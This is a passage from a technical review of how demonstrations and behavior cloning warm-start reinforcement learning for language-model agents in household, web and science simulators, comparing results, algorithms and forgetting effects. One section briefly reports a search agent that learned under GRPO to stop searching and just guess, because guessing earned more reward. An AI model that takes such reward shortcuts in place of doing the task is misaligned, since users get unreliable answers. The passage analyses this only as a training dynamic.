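| GiGPO | 86.7 | 90.8 |
| GraphGPO | 92.6 | 94.8 |
| MCGPO | 93.7 | 96.3 |

Other researchers got similar results when they ran the code. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) retrained the 1.5B model and got 75.8% with GRPO and 85.5% with GiGPO, both within about 3 points of the original scores. Its own method reached 90.1%.

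Before training, the 1.5B model solved 0.0% of the tasks that involve placing two objects. GRPO raised this to 53.5% and MCGPO to 88.8%. The model could already do some of the one-object tasks, and practice on those probably carried over because both kinds of task use the same commands.

A 7B model trained without demonstrations finished at 96.3%, while Song and colleagues' 7B model, which had cloned more than 3,000 demonstrations, finished at 72.4%. The gap is wider with PPO, which raised an untuned Qwen model to 80.4% but lowered a cloned Llama model to 29.1%. A gap that large must come from something other than the demonstrations.

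### What the agents had instead of demonstrations

One difference is that the agents in the table above see a list of admissible actions at every step. *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, which builds on Feng and colleagues' code, gives an example in which the task is to put two knives in a drawer. The first prompt lists about 36 commands, nearly all of them to go somewhere, for the model to choose from. Without such a list, Che and colleagues' untrained 7B model solved only 0.02% of tasks.

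Whether GRPO can start learning depends on the policy's initial success rate, because a group gives a useful comparison only if it contains both a success and a failure. With groups of eight, about 72% are useful at the untrained 7B model's success rate of 14.8%, and about 28% at the 1.5B model's 4.1%. At 0.02%, a run of 4,000 groups would contain about six useful ones, unless those few were enough to raise the success rate.

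The Qwen2.5 models are also newer than Llama-2 and perform better with prompting alone. With ReAct, a prompting method that has the model alternate between reasoning and acting, Qwen2.5-7B solved 31.2% of tasks without further training.

The number of attempts also differs. Zhang and colleagues trained for 250 updates, each with eight attempts at 16 tasks, for a total of 32,000 attempts of up to 50 steps. Kruengkrai and Yoshino's 8B Llama model cloned 42 demonstrations, made at most 4,000 attempts, and reached 92% on both ALFWorld test sets. A few dozen demonstrations may therefore have saved close to 30,000 attempts, although the two studies differ in model, training method and test procedure. That saving is modest in a text simulator, but on a physical robot, 32,000 attempts at one minute each would take 22 days of continuous operation.

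MCGPO also decides which actions to compare using rules that people wrote about each task, such as which steps count as progress and which ones become possible next. These rules are a form of expert knowledge, but they contributed little here. GraphGPO, which doesn't use them, scored only 1.0 to 1.5 points lower.

### When the menu is too long

Exploring without demonstrations also failed in ScienceWorld, another text simulator. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO in four environments, including ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. With no expert demonstrations, the model improved from 25.8% to 73.0% in ALFWorld but stayed near zero in ScienceWorld even after extensive training, so the team then cloned expert runs. Cloning brought the model to 18.0% in ScienceWorld, and 150 updates of reinforcement learning raised it to 38.2%.

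ScienceWorld's prompt also has a menu, but a much less helpful one. It lists templates such as `connect OBJ to OBJ` and, separately, the objects that can fill the gaps. One printed example has 23 templates and 37 objects. Five of the templates take two objects and 15 take one, which gives

$$5 \times 37 \times 36 + 15 \times 37 + 3 = 7{,}218$$

possible commands, about 200 times as many as in the ALFWorld kitchen. Most of them make no sense. The reward subtracted 0.1 for an invalid action, so failed attempts could still differ, and GRPO could in principle have learned to avoid bad commands. That wasn't enough to produce successes.

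This is the strongest evidence for the warm start in an embodied environment, because the model, training algorithm and group size were the same in both simulators. It is also consistent with the argument from first successes, since ScienceWorld's experiments are longer and more intricate than ALFWorld's chores.

### Experiments that drop only the supervised stage

The same study compares two starting models in ALFWorld, in something close to a paired test. The first had no supervised stage, only 20 updates of reinforcement learning on WebShop. The second had a warm-up of 100 steps of supervised training. About 83% of the warm-up data came from ScienceWorld experts, and the rest were the first model's attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop, successful or not. The second model had therefore seen no expert demonstrations of ALFWorld.

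Both models then trained for 150 updates in a single environment per run, with and without written reasoning before each action. The third environment in the table, Sokoban, is a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and the warm-up included no data from it. Each figure is the percentage success rate in the environment the model trained in.

| Environment | With reasoning, no warm-up | With reasoning, warm-up | No reasoning, no warm-up | No reasoning, warm-up |
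|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 73.0 | 82.5 | 77.0 | 73.2 |
| WebShop | 58.0 | 67.0 | 62.0 | 52.8 |
| Sokoban | 48.5 | 49.8 | 35.5 | 74.8 |

When the models reasoned, the warm-up added about 9 points in each of the two environments it covered and almost nothing in Sokoban. In ALFWorld, the warmed-up model started slightly lower than the one without a warm-up (21.9% against 25.8%), so the benefit came from faster learning afterwards.

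Without reasoning, the pattern does not hold. The warm-up lowered scores by 4 points in ALFWorld and 9 in WebShop, but raised them by 39 in Sokoban, which it had never covered. It is hard to explain all six comparisons with a single account of what the warm-up taught. The 9.5-point gain in ALFWorld is the closest we have to a direct measurement of a warm start's value there, but it is weak evidence.

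Two other studies used models that read images. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress*, trained a 7B Qwen2.5-VL model to watch a video of a task and estimate its completion from 0 to 100. The model is not a policy, because it doesn't act, but the team trained it in all three ways: supervised only, reinforcement learning only, and a short supervised stage followed by reinforcement learning. The supervised examples contained written reasoning that broke the task into steps and marked off the completed ones.

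| Training | Average error, simulated chores | Correct about whether the task is finished, simulated chores | Average error, real-world videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.87 | 49.4% | 28.32 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 7.21 | 49.0% | 23.58 |
| Supervised only | 2.77 | 96.1% | 23.03 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 2.19 | 98.8% | 19.25 |

The reward here was dense, growing as the estimate came closer to the truth, so a shortage of first successes can't explain the results. Reinforcement learning alone removed most of the error on the simulated chores, but it left the model no better at recognising a finished task, even though part of the reward was for doing so. On the real-world videos, reinforcement learning alone did about as well as supervised training alone, and doing both was clearly better than either.

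The supervised stage may be more important than usual for this model. At each step, the model reads a short piece of video and the reasoning it wrote about earlier pieces, so poor reasoning early on becomes poor input later. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone did not bring out the detailed step-by-step analysis that the method needs.

*RoboGPT-R1* (Liu, Nie et al., 2026) trained a 3B Qwen2.5-VL model to write plans for household tasks in EB-ALFRED, a benchmark built on ALFRED. The model scored 1.33% before training, 42.00% after supervised training on plans from a stronger model, and 55.33% after reinforcement learning with GRPO. GRPO improved results on all six task types, most of all on long tasks, where success rose from 26% to 50%. Liu and colleagues say they put the supervised stage first because reinforcement learning alone is unstable early in training.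 They published no comparison with reinforcement learning alone, so their results don't show how large this problem is.

Such a run would still have relied on demonstrations, because the main part of the reward compares the model's plan with an expert's reference plan. This part is $k/n$, where $n$ is the number of actions in the reference and $k$ is the length of the longest sequence of actions that appears in the same order in both plans. If the reference is to pick up the apple, open the fridge, put the apple in and close the fridge, a model that opens the fridge before picking up the apple matches three of the four actions in order and gets 0.75, although its plan would work just as well. A plan that contains the whole reference plus unnecessary steps gets 1. The second stage is therefore partly imitation too.

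### A search agent that stopped searching

A comparison from outside embodied tasks shows a different way exploration can fail. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, trained a 2B model to answer factual questions using a search tool and tested it on seven question sets. The average score was 23.3 with GRPO alone, 38.2 after supervised training on about 4,000 example searches, and 46.1 when GRPO followed that training.

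The model that skipped the supervised stage had some successes from the start because it could answer some questions from memory, but late in training it stopped using the search tool and just guessed. Suppose a guess is right 20% of the time and a clumsy search leads to the right answer 10% of the time. GRPO will then favour guessing, so the model will search less often and miss the practice that could have made searching work better than guessing. Supervised training avoids this by making the model competent at searching before reinforcement learning begins.

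The model had also been trained on searching before, in a stage that included 200 billion tokens of recorded agent behaviour, 60 billion of them from online research. A few thousand examples in the exact format of the task produced an effect that this much larger body of general experience had not.

A household agent can't complete a task by guessing, since it can't heat an egg without going to the microwave. So this failure should be rarer in embodied tasks with a sparse reward. The failure could return if the reward penalises errors, which is why Dai and colleagues also penalise early failures.

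### The studies side by side

The table puts together the results with and without demonstrations. Scores are success rates in percent unless it says otherwise.

| Study and task | Base model | Action menu | Reward | Without demonstrations | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, ALFWorld | Llama-2-7B-Chat | One worked example in the prompt | 1 for success | 0.0 (untuned, no exploration) | 72.4 |
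| Song and colleagues, WebShop (average reward) | Llama-2-7B-Chat | One worked example in the prompt | Partial credit from 0 to 1 | 51.2 | 67.4 |
| Feng and colleagues, ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | Full list at every step | Based on success | 90.8 | Not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues, ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | Full list at every step | Based on success, with task rules for comparing actions | 96.3 | Not tested |
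| *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, ALFWorld | Llama-3.1-8B | Full list at every step | 10 for success, −0.1 for invalid actions | 73.0 | 82.5 (experts from ScienceWorld only) |
| *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, ScienceWorld | Llama-3.1-8B | Templates and objects | 10 for success, −0.1 for invalid actions | Near 0 | 38.2 |
| Liu and colleagues, EB-ALFRED | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Numbered actions | Format and overlap with a reference plan | Not tested | 55.3 |
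| Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, progress estimates (error, lower is better) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None, since the model doesn't act | Closeness to true progress | 7.21 | 2.19 |
| Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, web search (not embodied) | Youtu-LLM-2B | Search or answer | 1 for a correct answer | 23.3 | 46.1 |

Training with demonstrations did better in every row that reports trained results both with and without them. But only one of those rows is about ALFWorld, and its demonstrations came from another environment. The studies with the best ALFWorld scores never tried a warm start, and Song and colleagues never tried exploration alone on ALFWorld.

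Comparing the rows doesn't fill the gap, because the studies differ in too many ways. Song and colleagues' model is older, had no list of commands, and made one attempt at each training task. Zhang and colleagues' model had the list and made 32,000 attempts. For testing, Song and colleagues ran the finished model once on 134 unseen tasks, while Zhang and colleagues averaged the last five checks on a fixed set of 128 validation tasks.

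The choice of algorithm can matter as much as the demonstrations. Among the 7B Qwen models, switching from GRPO to MCGPO added 19 points, twice what the warm-up added in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. If a study combined a warm start with plain GRPO and compared the result with another study's MCGPO run, the gap would mostly reflect the difference in algorithms.

Final scores on ALFWorld also leave little room for a warm start to show a benefit. Zhen and colleagues' agents, which cloned demonstrations first, solved 97.0% to 97.8% of unseen tasks. MCGPO reached 96.3% without demonstrations, which is about five failures in 128 tasks. When the prompt lists the commands, the number of attempts needed to reach a given score would be a more informative measure, but none of these studies compares the two approaches that way.

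## Which demonstrations, and how many, make the best starting point?

The best starting point is the cloned policy that scores highest after reinforcement fine-tuning. This is often, but not always, the policy that scores highest right after cloning. The score after cloning is an average, so it may not show how few tasks give GRPO a mix of successes and failures to learn from, as with Hou and colleagues' software agent.

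Suppose policy A always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest, while policy B has a 40% chance of solving each task on any attempt. Policy A scores higher. But if each policy attempts a task eight times, policy A's attempts never include both a success and a failure, while policy B's do 98% of the time. GRPO would therefore not improve policy A but could greatly improve policy B. Song and colleagues' cloned model resembled policy A because it kept failing the same tasks.

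### Does the score after cloning predict the final score?

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, using mathematics problems rather than embodied tasks. They trained hundreds of language models of up to 12 billion parameters with supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO. In one set of runs with Llama-3-8B, the score after the supervised stage explained only 43% of the variation in the final score.

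Pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, was a better predictor when k was large. Pass@8 would be 60% for policy A and 98% for policy B. Loss on examples outside the training set was also a better predictor, because it rises when a model starts to memorise its demonstrations.

Some changes that raised the score after cloning lowered the final score. Eight passes through the same examples gave a better score than two passes after cloning, but a visibly worse one after reinforcement learning. Training only on the shortest worked solutions also raised the score quickly, because they are close to what the model would write anyway, but models trained on a random mix of lengths finished higher. Still, less cloning is not always better. In most of Kang and colleagues' experiments, two passes through half of the examples beat one pass through all of them, both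 before and after reinforcement learning.

### Adding reasoning to the same demonstrations

In an embodied study, the score after cloning was a much better guide. *ERA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on two benchmarks, the household tasks of EB-ALFRED and the robot-arm tasks of EB-Manipulation, in which the model writes seven numbers to move the arm. Recorded demonstrations often contain little or no reasoning, so the study tested three kinds of extra supervised data.

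| Supervised data | EB-ALFRED | EB-Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw demonstrations | 913 episodes (8,834 steps), 74 tokens per step | 622 episodes (4,249 steps), 104 tokens per step |
| Demonstrations with added reasoning | The same episodes, 160 tokens per step | The same episodes, 284 tokens per step |
| Questions about the environment | 48,190 questions about the order of actions | 15,332 questions about where objects are |
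| Outside knowledge | 10,000 general reasoning problems | 11,413 spatial reasoning problems |

GPT-4o added reasoning to each step of the household demonstrations by writing a description of the image, a reflection on what had happened so far, and a plan. It often described the robot-arm scenes wrongly, so rules generated those descriptions from the simulator's data instead. In most of the household questions, the model had to supply one action hidden from a recorded sequence. The model trained on the questions or the outside problems before it trained on the demonstrations.

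The table gives success rates in percent on types of task that the model never trained on.

| Supervised data | EB-ALFRED, after cloning | EB-ALFRED, after reinforcement learning | EB-Manipulation, after cloning | EB-Manipulation, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raw demonstrations | 32 | 36 | 7.3 | 21.9 |
| Added reasoning | 37 | 49 | 26.1 | 35.5 |
| Raw, plus environment questions | 39 | 42 | 9.4 | 22.9 |
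| Raw, plus outside knowledge | 35 | 46 | 18.8 | 27.1 |
| Added reasoning, plus environment questions | 47 | 60 | 32.3 | 43.8 |
| Added reasoning, plus outside knowledge | 44 | 55 | 31.3 | 37.5 |

Without any supervised data, the model still scored 0 on both benchmarks after reinforcement learning, even though the reward gave partial credit for reaching subgoals. Starting from raw demonstrations raised the scores above 0, but the final scores were lower than with any other data set. Adding reasoning to the household demonstrations increased the training text by about 0.8 million tokens and raised the final score by 13 points. The environment questions came to about 19 million tokens and raised the score by 6 points.

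The reasoning may help partly by giving the agent a memory. Chen and colleagues' agent reads only its latest reasoning, action and feedback, so the reflection has to include any earlier history the agent needs. When they removed the reflection from the input, the best cloned model's success rate on the household tasks fell from 47% to 40%.

Across the data sets, scores before and after reinforcement learning had a correlation of 0.88 to 0.97, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the score after cloning reliably predicts the final one. Much of that correlation comes from the two combined data sets, which were ahead at both stages. For the four simpler data sets on the household tasks, the correlation is only 0.56. The data set with environment questions scored 39 after cloning, against 37 for the one with added reasoning, but finished behind it, at 42 against 49. Judging by the scores, there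 were about 100 unseen tasks, so either gap could be chance. The score after cloning therefore seems good enough to spot a much better data set, but not to choose between close ones.

The choice of test tasks also matters. On the types of household task the model had trained on, all six data sets finished between 64% and 70%, so testing only on those tasks would have hidden most of the difference between the data sets.

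The reinforcement stage had as much influence on the final score as the data did. The best cloned model solved 47% of the unseen household tasks. Reinforcement training from that model ended at 46% when the reward covered only success, and at 60% when it also covered subgoals and invalid actions. Zhai and colleagues' method, starting from Chen and colleagues' best cloned model, finished at 30%. The best starting point for one reinforcement method may therefore not be the best for another.

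### Actions that the demonstrations happened to miss

A cloned policy can also be a poor starting point because it never tries something that the expert would sometimes have done. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, analyse this problem using the idea of coverage. A policy $\hat\pi$ covers the expert's actions with parameter $\gamma$ if, for every state $s$ and action $a$,

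$$\hat\pi(a \mid s) \ge \gamma\,\pi_{\text{expert}}(a \mid s)$$

A policy with $\gamma = 0.1$ may need ten times as many attempts as the expert to try a given expert action. If $\gamma$ is 0, the policy may never try it.

Their analysis starts with a small set of states and actions, where cloning amounts to counting. If the demonstrations visit state $s$ a total of $n(s)$ times and take action $a$ there $n(s,a)$ times, the cloned policy is

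$$\hat\pi_{\text{clone}}(a \mid s) = \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)}$$

The clone assigns probability zero to any action that never appears in its demonstrations. Suppose an expert looking for an egg goes to the fridge 90% of the time and to the countertop 10% of the time. There is a 35% chance that ten demonstrations include no trip to the countertop. The clone would then never go there, so it couldn't learn from its own attempts to find an egg on the countertop. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that in some tasks a small demonstration set produces such a clone at least half the time, and that no number of further attempts by the clone will then reveal a nearly optimal policy.

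Their remedy starts by treating every possible expert as equally likely. It then uses the demonstrations to update those likelihoods and averages over the experts that remain plausible. This average is called the posterior policy. With $A$ possible actions, it is

$$\hat\pi_{\text{post}}(a \mid s) = \frac{n(s,a)+1}{n(s)+A}$$

With five possible actions, the posterior policy now gives the countertop a probability of 1/15, or 6.7%. The full method mixes a share of this policy into the clone. For a ten-step task, that share is one tenth under the theory, so the agent would go to the countertop about once in 150 visits.

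The extra variety fades where demonstrations are plentiful. After 1,000 recorded visits to a state, the posterior policy would give an action that never appeared there a probability of only 0.1%. This is why the mixture keeps the same guarantee on performance before reinforcement learning as ordinary cloning. In states with few demonstrations, the clone's actions are already partly guesswork, so varying them does little harm. Adding the same amount of randomness in every state also disrupts actions that the clone had learned well. To keep the guarantee, this uniform randomness would have to shrink as demonstrations accumulate, reducing coverage.

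A language model never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so the proof doesn't apply to it literally. But an action with a probability of one in a million would probably not appear in tens of thousands of attempts, which has the same practical effect.

Wagenmaker and colleagues' own experiments used diffusion models, which produce a robot's movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers. They trained a set of simple predictors on resampled versions of the demonstrations and measured how much the predictors disagreed in each state. They then added noise to the expert's actions in proportion to the disagreement and trained the policy to imitate these noisier actions. The table gives success rates in percent on 16 simulated kitchen tasks.

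| Cloning method | Before improvement | After 1,000 attempts per task | After 2,000 attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.2 | 33.1 | 36.3 |
| Same noise in every state | 20.9 | 43.1 | 47.6 |
| Posterior | 23.5 | 55.1 | 63.4 |

The ordinary and posterior clones were almost equal at the start but 27 points apart at the end. The improvement method did not change the policies, though. A separate network learned from the attempts which actions tend to succeed, and at test time it chose the best of several actions the policy proposed. Such a method benefits directly when the policy proposes a wider range of actions.

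An experiment on a simulated lifting task supports that explanation. Success was 82.7% when the ordinary clone made the practice attempts and the posterior clone proposed actions at test time, about the same as when the posterior clone did both. When the two swapped roles, success was 29.4%. The benefit therefore came from better actions to choose from at test time, not from better practice data. With a policy-gradient method, which does change the policy, the posterior clone still needed only about half as many samples as the ordinary clone to reach 75% success on a harder simulated task.

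The method also worked on a physical robot arm, although the test was small. Each clone learned from ten human demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot. After 100 practice attempts, the ordinary clone improved from 3 to 5 successes in 20 trials, and the posterior clone from 7 to 13. Nobody has yet shown that the same change to cloning helps a language model.

### Failed attempts and roads not taken

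Demonstrations from another language model often include many failures. In WebShop, a simulated online store, GPT-4 succeeded in only 4,106 of 11,338 attempts. Keeping only the successes leaves the hardest tasks without demonstrations, and filtered self-imitation, which trains the policy on its own successful attempts, only partly fills that gap. Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, found that about half of the WebShop tasks without a demonstration remained unsolved after several rounds of this training.

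Their method looks for the useful parts of an expert's failed attempt by restarting the cloned model from five evenly spaced points along it. If the model fails from the beginning but succeeds from the first of these points, the expert's actions up to there probably helped, and the model trains on them. If the model succeeds from one point but fails from the next, the expert probably made a mistake in between. The method leaves those actions out and looks for a later point from which the model succeeds, so that the model can also learn how the expert recovered.

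Lan and colleagues tested this with Llama-3-8B on WebShop and ScienceWorld. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Training | WebShop, 11,338 expert attempts | WebShop, 2,835 expert attempts | ScienceWorld, 2,120 expert attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning every attempt | 37.2 | 39.6 | 53.0 |
| Cloning successes only | 46.4 | 39.6 | 61.0 |
| Then filtered self-imitation | 53.6 | 41.4 | 62.5 |
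| With useful actions from failures | 58.4 | 46.8 | 68.5 |
| With GPT-3.5's attempts as well | 62.0 | 50.0 | Not tested |

Cloning the failures along with the successes lowered scores by 9 points on the larger WebShop set and 8 on ScienceWorld. It made no difference on the smaller WebShop set, probably because the benefit of more examples offset the harm from bad ones. Once the method had picked out the useful actions, training with the failures scored 5 to 6 points higher than filtered self-imitation with the same number of attempts per task. Adding attempts by GPT-3.5, a weaker model that cost about a thirtieth as much, raised scores by another 3 to 4 points. Like Hou and colleagues' method, this one needs an environment that can restart partway through an episode.

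Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, improve the starting point with data on what happens when the agent acts differently from the expert. At each state in the demonstrations, the model proposes alternative actions and the environment carries them out, with no reward needed. In one version, the model trains to predict what the environment will show after each action. In the other, it uses the results of the alternatives to write an explanation of why the expert's action was better, and trains on that explanation. The researchers then ran the same amount of GRPO, with the same settings, from each starting point. The table gives the success rates for Llama-3.1-8B.

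| Supervised stage | ALFWorld, before GRPO | ALFWorld, after GRPO | WebShop, before GRPO | WebShop, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 80.5 | 93.8 | 47.3 | 80.5 |
| With prediction of results | 85.9 | 97.7 | 58.6 | 91.4 |
| With explanations | 85.2 | 98.5 | 58.2 | 89.8 |

On ALFWorld, the explanation-trained model led plain cloning by 4.7 points both before and after GRPO. That is a large effect with success rates so close to 100%, since it cut failures from 6.2% to 1.5%. On WebShop, the model trained to predict results led by 11 points at both stages. A 3B Llama model and a 7B Qwen model showed the same pattern.

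The same experiment includes the kind of matched comparison that was missing for ALFWorld. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also ran GRPO directly on the untrained models, with the same settings and number of steps. These runs had the lowest final scores on ALFWorld, WebShop and a search task, and their training was unstable.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also tried a simpler method, having a model write reasoning for the expert's actions without trying any alternative actions. This lowered the cloned model's score from 80.5% to 74.2% on ALFWorld and from 47.3% to 25.0% on WebShop, which seems to contradict the large gains Chen and colleagues got from added reasoning. The quality of the reasoning may explain the difference. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o look at each image and used simulator data where GPT-4o was unreliable, while Zhang, Chen and colleagues suspect that the reasoning from their simpler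 method contained invented facts.

### Who should demonstrate?

An efficient expert is not always a good one to copy. Ramrakhya, Batra and colleagues (2023) showed this in *PIRLNav* with a simulated robot that must find an object, such as a bed, in a house it has never seen. The policy was a conventional neural network, not a language model. They compared human demonstrations with two kinds that programs can generate automatically. One program computed the shortest path to the object. The other explored the edges of the known area until the object came into view, then took the shortest path to it.

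After reinforcement learning, the policy that had first been trained to imitate people did best, even when Ramrakhya and colleagues sized the demonstration sets so that all three cloned policies had equal success on the training houses. This is probably because shortest-path demonstrations depend on knowing where the object is, which the policy doesn't. A policy that copies them never sees an example of searching a room, finding nothing and leaving. The people had to search, so their demonstrations include this behaviour.

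The same reasoning favours a stronger language model as the demonstrator, provided that it sees only what the student will see. *TSBPO* (Yu, Mu and Zhang, 2026) warm-started Qwen2.5-1.5B on only successful episodes from GPT-5.6 Sol, which acted under a prompt like the student's, with the same list of admissible actions. The ALFWorld set contained 3,040 turns, or roughly 320 episodes if they averaged 9 or 10 turns each, as in Tao and colleagues' data from a similar model.

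The cloned model solved 66% of seen ALFWorld tasks and 52% of WebShop tasks. After reinforcement learning, it solved 97.8% of seen and 96.6% of unseen ALFWorld tasks, and 81.1% of WebShop tasks. Yu and colleagues warn against treating the differences as before-and-after gains, because they tested the cloned model with fewer attempts per task and, on ALFWorld, with compressed weights.

These results don't show how much the strong demonstrator contributed. The best 1.5B model trained without demonstrations, from Zhang and colleagues' MCGPO, reached 93.7% on ALFWorld after 32,000 attempts. Yu and colleagues used a different reinforcement method and up to 36,750 attempts, more than half of which started partway through an episode. They did not try a weaker demonstrator or leave out the supervised stage, so the extra few points could come from any of these differences.

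### How many, and when to stop cloning

Reinforcement learning adds less once the demonstration set passes a certain size. With 20,000 human demonstrations, Ramrakhya and colleagues' robot found the target object in 52.0% of episodes after behavior cloning and 61.9% after reinforcement learning. Larger sets raised both scores but eventually narrowed the gap between them. Fewer than half of their 77,000 demonstrations were enough to reach 90% of the best final result. The full set took people about 2,378 hours to record, so stopping at half would have saved more than 1,000 hours.

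With language models in ALFWorld, the useful number of demonstrations is much smaller, as the result with 42 suggests, and the benefit of adding more can drop suddenly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate different fractions of their demonstrations. The success rate was 24.2% with an eighth of the set, 46.1% with a quarter, 77.3% with half and 80.5% with all of it. Doubling the data from a quarter to a half added 31 points, and doubling it again added 3. Training on half of the demonstrations plus the agent's own alternative actions did better than cloning the full set, and on WebShop an eighth was enough to do so. They didn't run GRPO from these smaller sets, so a model that started from a quarter of the demonstrations might have ended up nearly as high after GRPO.

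Demonstrations also take computation to produce. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) measured this for agents that click and type on web pages, which are not embodied tasks. A 70B Llama model produced demonstrations for an 8B one, and the computation counted for each demonstration included the larger model's failed attempts. Reinforcement learning then started from different points in the 8B model's supervised training. The study covered 1,370 training configurations. The table gives success rates in percent on new instances of the training tasks, for short web tasks (MiniWoB++) and harder office tasks (WorkArena).

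| Model | MiniWoB++ | WorkArena |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained 8B | 29.5 | 8.3 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 43.5 | 8.0 |
| Cloning only | 55.2 | 28.4 |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 67.2 | 35.4 |
| 70B teacher | 63.2 | 36.0 |

On MiniWoB++, the best approach was to clone briefly and then switch to reinforcement learning. This matched the peak performance of cloning alone with about 6 exaFLOPs of computation instead of 11 (an exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations). Reinforcement learning with no cloning did worse. On WorkArena, reinforcement learning alone solved no new instances of the training tasks, and 14 of the 33 tasks remained unsolved however the model was trained.

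The best settings for reinforcement learning also depended on how much cloning came before it. Concentrating practice on harder tasks and showing the model its error messages both helped without a warm start but could hurt after one. Giving later rewards nearly full weight worked best with little or no cloning, while a heavily cloned model did better when later rewards counted for much less. Part of the reason is probably that long cloning makes a model's choices less varied, which also slows its later progress. Most of the studies here use the same settings for every starting point, so their comparisons may favour whichever starting point those settings suit.

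### When supervised data makes the start worse

Bad demonstrations do more harm to a model that can already do part of the task. In *VideoAuto-R1*, Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL to answer questions about videos, which is not an embodied task. They first tried supervised training on an existing set of examples with written reasoning, but this made the model worse than it was before. They attribute this to poor reasoning in the examples, since reasoning data for video is expensive to collect and often wrong. They dropped the supervised stage, specified the answer format in the prompt, and ran GRPO on 83,000 questions.

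Kang and colleagues found something similar with Qwen3 on mathematics. Supervised training raised the model's score well above the base model's, but the more passes it made through the examples, the lower the model scored after GRPO. Some models that had improved during supervised training ended up scoring substantially lower than models that had skipped it.

In both cases the untrained model was already earning rewards. Qwen2.5-VL answered 66% of the questions correctly on one standard video test, so GRPO had successes to learn from at the start. Chen and colleagues' 3B model started at 0 on both of its benchmarks, and even training on the raw demonstrations, the weakest data set they tried, raised its score on the household tasks by 36 points.

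## What is lost from the warm start during reinforcement learning, and how is it kept?

Cloning trains the policy to reproduce every word of the expert's reply, but a sparse reward depends only on whether the agent completes the task. During reinforcement fine-tuning, the layout, wording and reasoning of a reply can all change without affecting the reward, as long as a program can still find a command in it. Skills that the policy seldom uses can also fade. If enough of them fade, the success rate falls and the policy has fewer successes to learn from. For example, PPO lowered the success rate of Song and colleagues' cloned ALFWorld agent from 60.0% to 22.1% on seen tasks, and Dai and colleagues' robot-arm model went through a long period of writing programs that crashed.

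### How the lessons wear away

Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models on ALFWorld and WebShop with GRPO and GiGPO. The share of valid actions rose quickly and levelled off. The models then went through cycles in which the probability they gave to valid attempts fell and their choices became more scattered, with partial recoveries in between.

Li and colleagues trace the cycles to the way the network represents agent tasks. Successful and failed attempts look much alike inside it, so an update that makes a failed attempt less likely can also make a successful one less likely. In a group of $G$ attempts, the average log-probability changes in proportion to

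$$\sum_{j=1}^{G} A_j c_j$$

where $A_j$ is the advantage of attempt $j$ and $c_j$ measures how strongly a change to that attempt carries over to the whole group. Take a group of eight with two successes, whose advantages are 1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. If $c_j$ is 0.5 for the successes and 1 for the failures, the sum is about −1.7, and the eight attempts become less likely on average.

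As the model's choices become more scattered, it repeats sentences within a reply more often. Training reinforces the repetition whenever such a reply still succeeds. Li and colleagues found that the repetition often outlasted the unstable period, and one run never recovered. The Llama 3.2 models could not produce valid attempts at first, so Li and colleagues trained them on part of a public collection of agent data before reinforcement learning. After GRPO, the 1B model scored 0% on WebShop, but it reached 79.7% when training also included a loss that teaches the network to tell successful attempts from failed ones.

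Forgetting can also happen in states that the policy rarely reaches. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał et al., 2024) describes a cloned agent that is decent throughout a task but makes small errors early on, so it seldom gets far. Reinforcement learning corrects the early errors, but because the policy uses the same parameters in every state, those updates damage its behavior in later ones. A household agent could similarly lose the ability to fetch a second object while still learning to place the first. The effect appeared in NetHack, a dungeon game, with a conventional network that had cloned a rule-based player. The clone scored about 5,000 points and rarely left the first level. Plain fine-tuning permanently lowered its score, while fine-tuning with an anchor raised it above 10,000.

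Cloning trains the policy but not the critic, so PPO's first advantage estimates can be badly wrong. For example, if the clone succeeds half of the time and an untrained critic predicts a reward of 0.9, successes get an advantage of 0.1 and failures get −0.9. The average is −0.4, so PPO makes most of what the clone does less likely. When Ramrakhya and colleagues gave their cloned navigation robot a randomly initialised critic, its success rate began to drop at once, then recovered and ended slightly higher than it started. GRPO avoids this problem because it has no critic.

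A falling success rate also weakens the signal that could reverse it, because fewer GRPO groups then contain any success. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, observed the end point of this process on arithmetic puzzles, which are not embodied. Under standard GRPO, a 3B model stopped producing correct answers to puzzles it had been able to solve. The share of informative groups fell to zero, and learning largely stopped within 150 steps, at 31.8%.

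Average scores can hide such losses, so Shen and colleagues split the change in success into two parts:

$$\text{net gain} = \text{attained gain} - \text{unrecovered loss}$$

The attained gain is the difference between the model's starting success rate on each problem and the best rate it ever reached. The unrecovered loss is how far the rate has since fallen from that best. For an 8B model on mathematics, the attained gain was 28.2 points and the unrecovered loss was 17.5, so the average success rate rose by only 10.7 points.

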